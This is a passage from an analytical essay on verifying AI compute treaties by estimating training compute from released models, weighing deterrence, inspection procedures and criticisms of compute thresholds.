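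A government can analyse another country's released model without permission, by downloading it if it is open or subscribing to the service that offers it, just as it can photograph foreign territory from space. The analysis also works when the developer trained at a hidden site or spread the run over many small ones, which is where Koopmanschap and Barten expected the search for chips to fail first. The two kinds of search therefore have different weaknesses, and a developer who hides a building from satellites could still be detected through the model.

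That could deter some violations even if detection is unreliable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, applies a condition from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Under the three-times rule, the verifier would accuse a violator at five times the threshold 70% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.4 times the gain to deter that violator. To deter a violator at twice the threshold, the penalty would have to exceed 2.9 times the gain. This calculation applies only to developers who release their models. A developer who keeps a model private avoids the test but gives up sales. That is a serious loss for a company, but perhaps not for a government that wants the model for its own use.

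An uncertain estimate is probably best used to decide whom to question. If the verifier asked for an explanation whenever the estimate exceeded the threshold itself, it would question 95% of violators that used five times the threshold and 24% of honest developers that used half of it. In the example of 21 models, that means about five unnecessary enquiries to reach the one violator, which is reasonable if each developer has to provide only a few documents.

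Existing proposals include such steps. Wasil and colleagues cite the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which a member state can request at short notice if it suspects a violation. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of chips and partial penalties.

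Cankaya warns that a treaty would collapse if the verifier treated every technical anomaly as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger. But if a violator can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the deterrent weakens. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

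### The case against

Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early and reliable warning signs", before a country gains a meaningful advantage from a violation. But by the time a verifier can test a model, its developer has finished training it and may have used it privately for months. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them. A late finding still allows penalties and may lead inspectors to the chips before the next run. That is useful for a treaty meant to limit a series of models, but much less so if a single model could do irreversible harm.

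A more basic objection is that training compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI and its co-authors make three criticisms of compute thresholds.

- Some compute adds much more ability than other compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which they think was its base model. They estimate that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.
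- Current rules leave out some of the compute that matters, such as the training of distillation teachers and of the models that score outputs in RL.
- Tools such as web search and coding environments make a finished model more capable without any further training.

Developers can also exploit these gaps deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four ways to make a model more capable while staying under a threshold: extensive fine-tuning, reusing existing models through distillation and similar methods, expanding a smaller trained model, and letting the model use more compute when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the last needs no extra training compute and that none of the regimes it examined attaches duties to it. A model could therefore be dangerous even if a verifier proved that it stayed below the threshold.

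Others consider total training compute too coarse a measure. Cankaya doesn't expect it to be sufficient against covert development and wants evidence of each piece of work the chips do. Scher and Thiergart use training size as a rough proxy for danger because it makes verification easier to discuss, but they doubt that the proxy will remain adequate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, so more honest developers would come close to a fixed threshold every year, and the number of false accusations would grow with them.

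The usual defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to select models for closer examination, and Epoch AI and its co-writers accept this. They point out that developers roughly decide a run's compute before it starts, that auditors can check it afterwards and that it can be compared across companies. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets, and they recommend updating the measure and combining it with direct tests of ability. However, these advantages belong mostly to compute figures from a developer's records, and an outsider's estimate from a finished model has few of them.

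A verifier who only wants to select models for examination may not need to convert benchmark scores into compute. The benchmark-based estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute was badly wrong, but it correctly indicated that V3 was among the more capable models of its time. A regulator could require an evaluation of any model above a set score, so an unusually efficient developer would face extra tests instead of a false accusation. Developers could still avoid evaluation by making their models deliberately underperform, and a high score would not prove a violation of a treaty that limits training compute.
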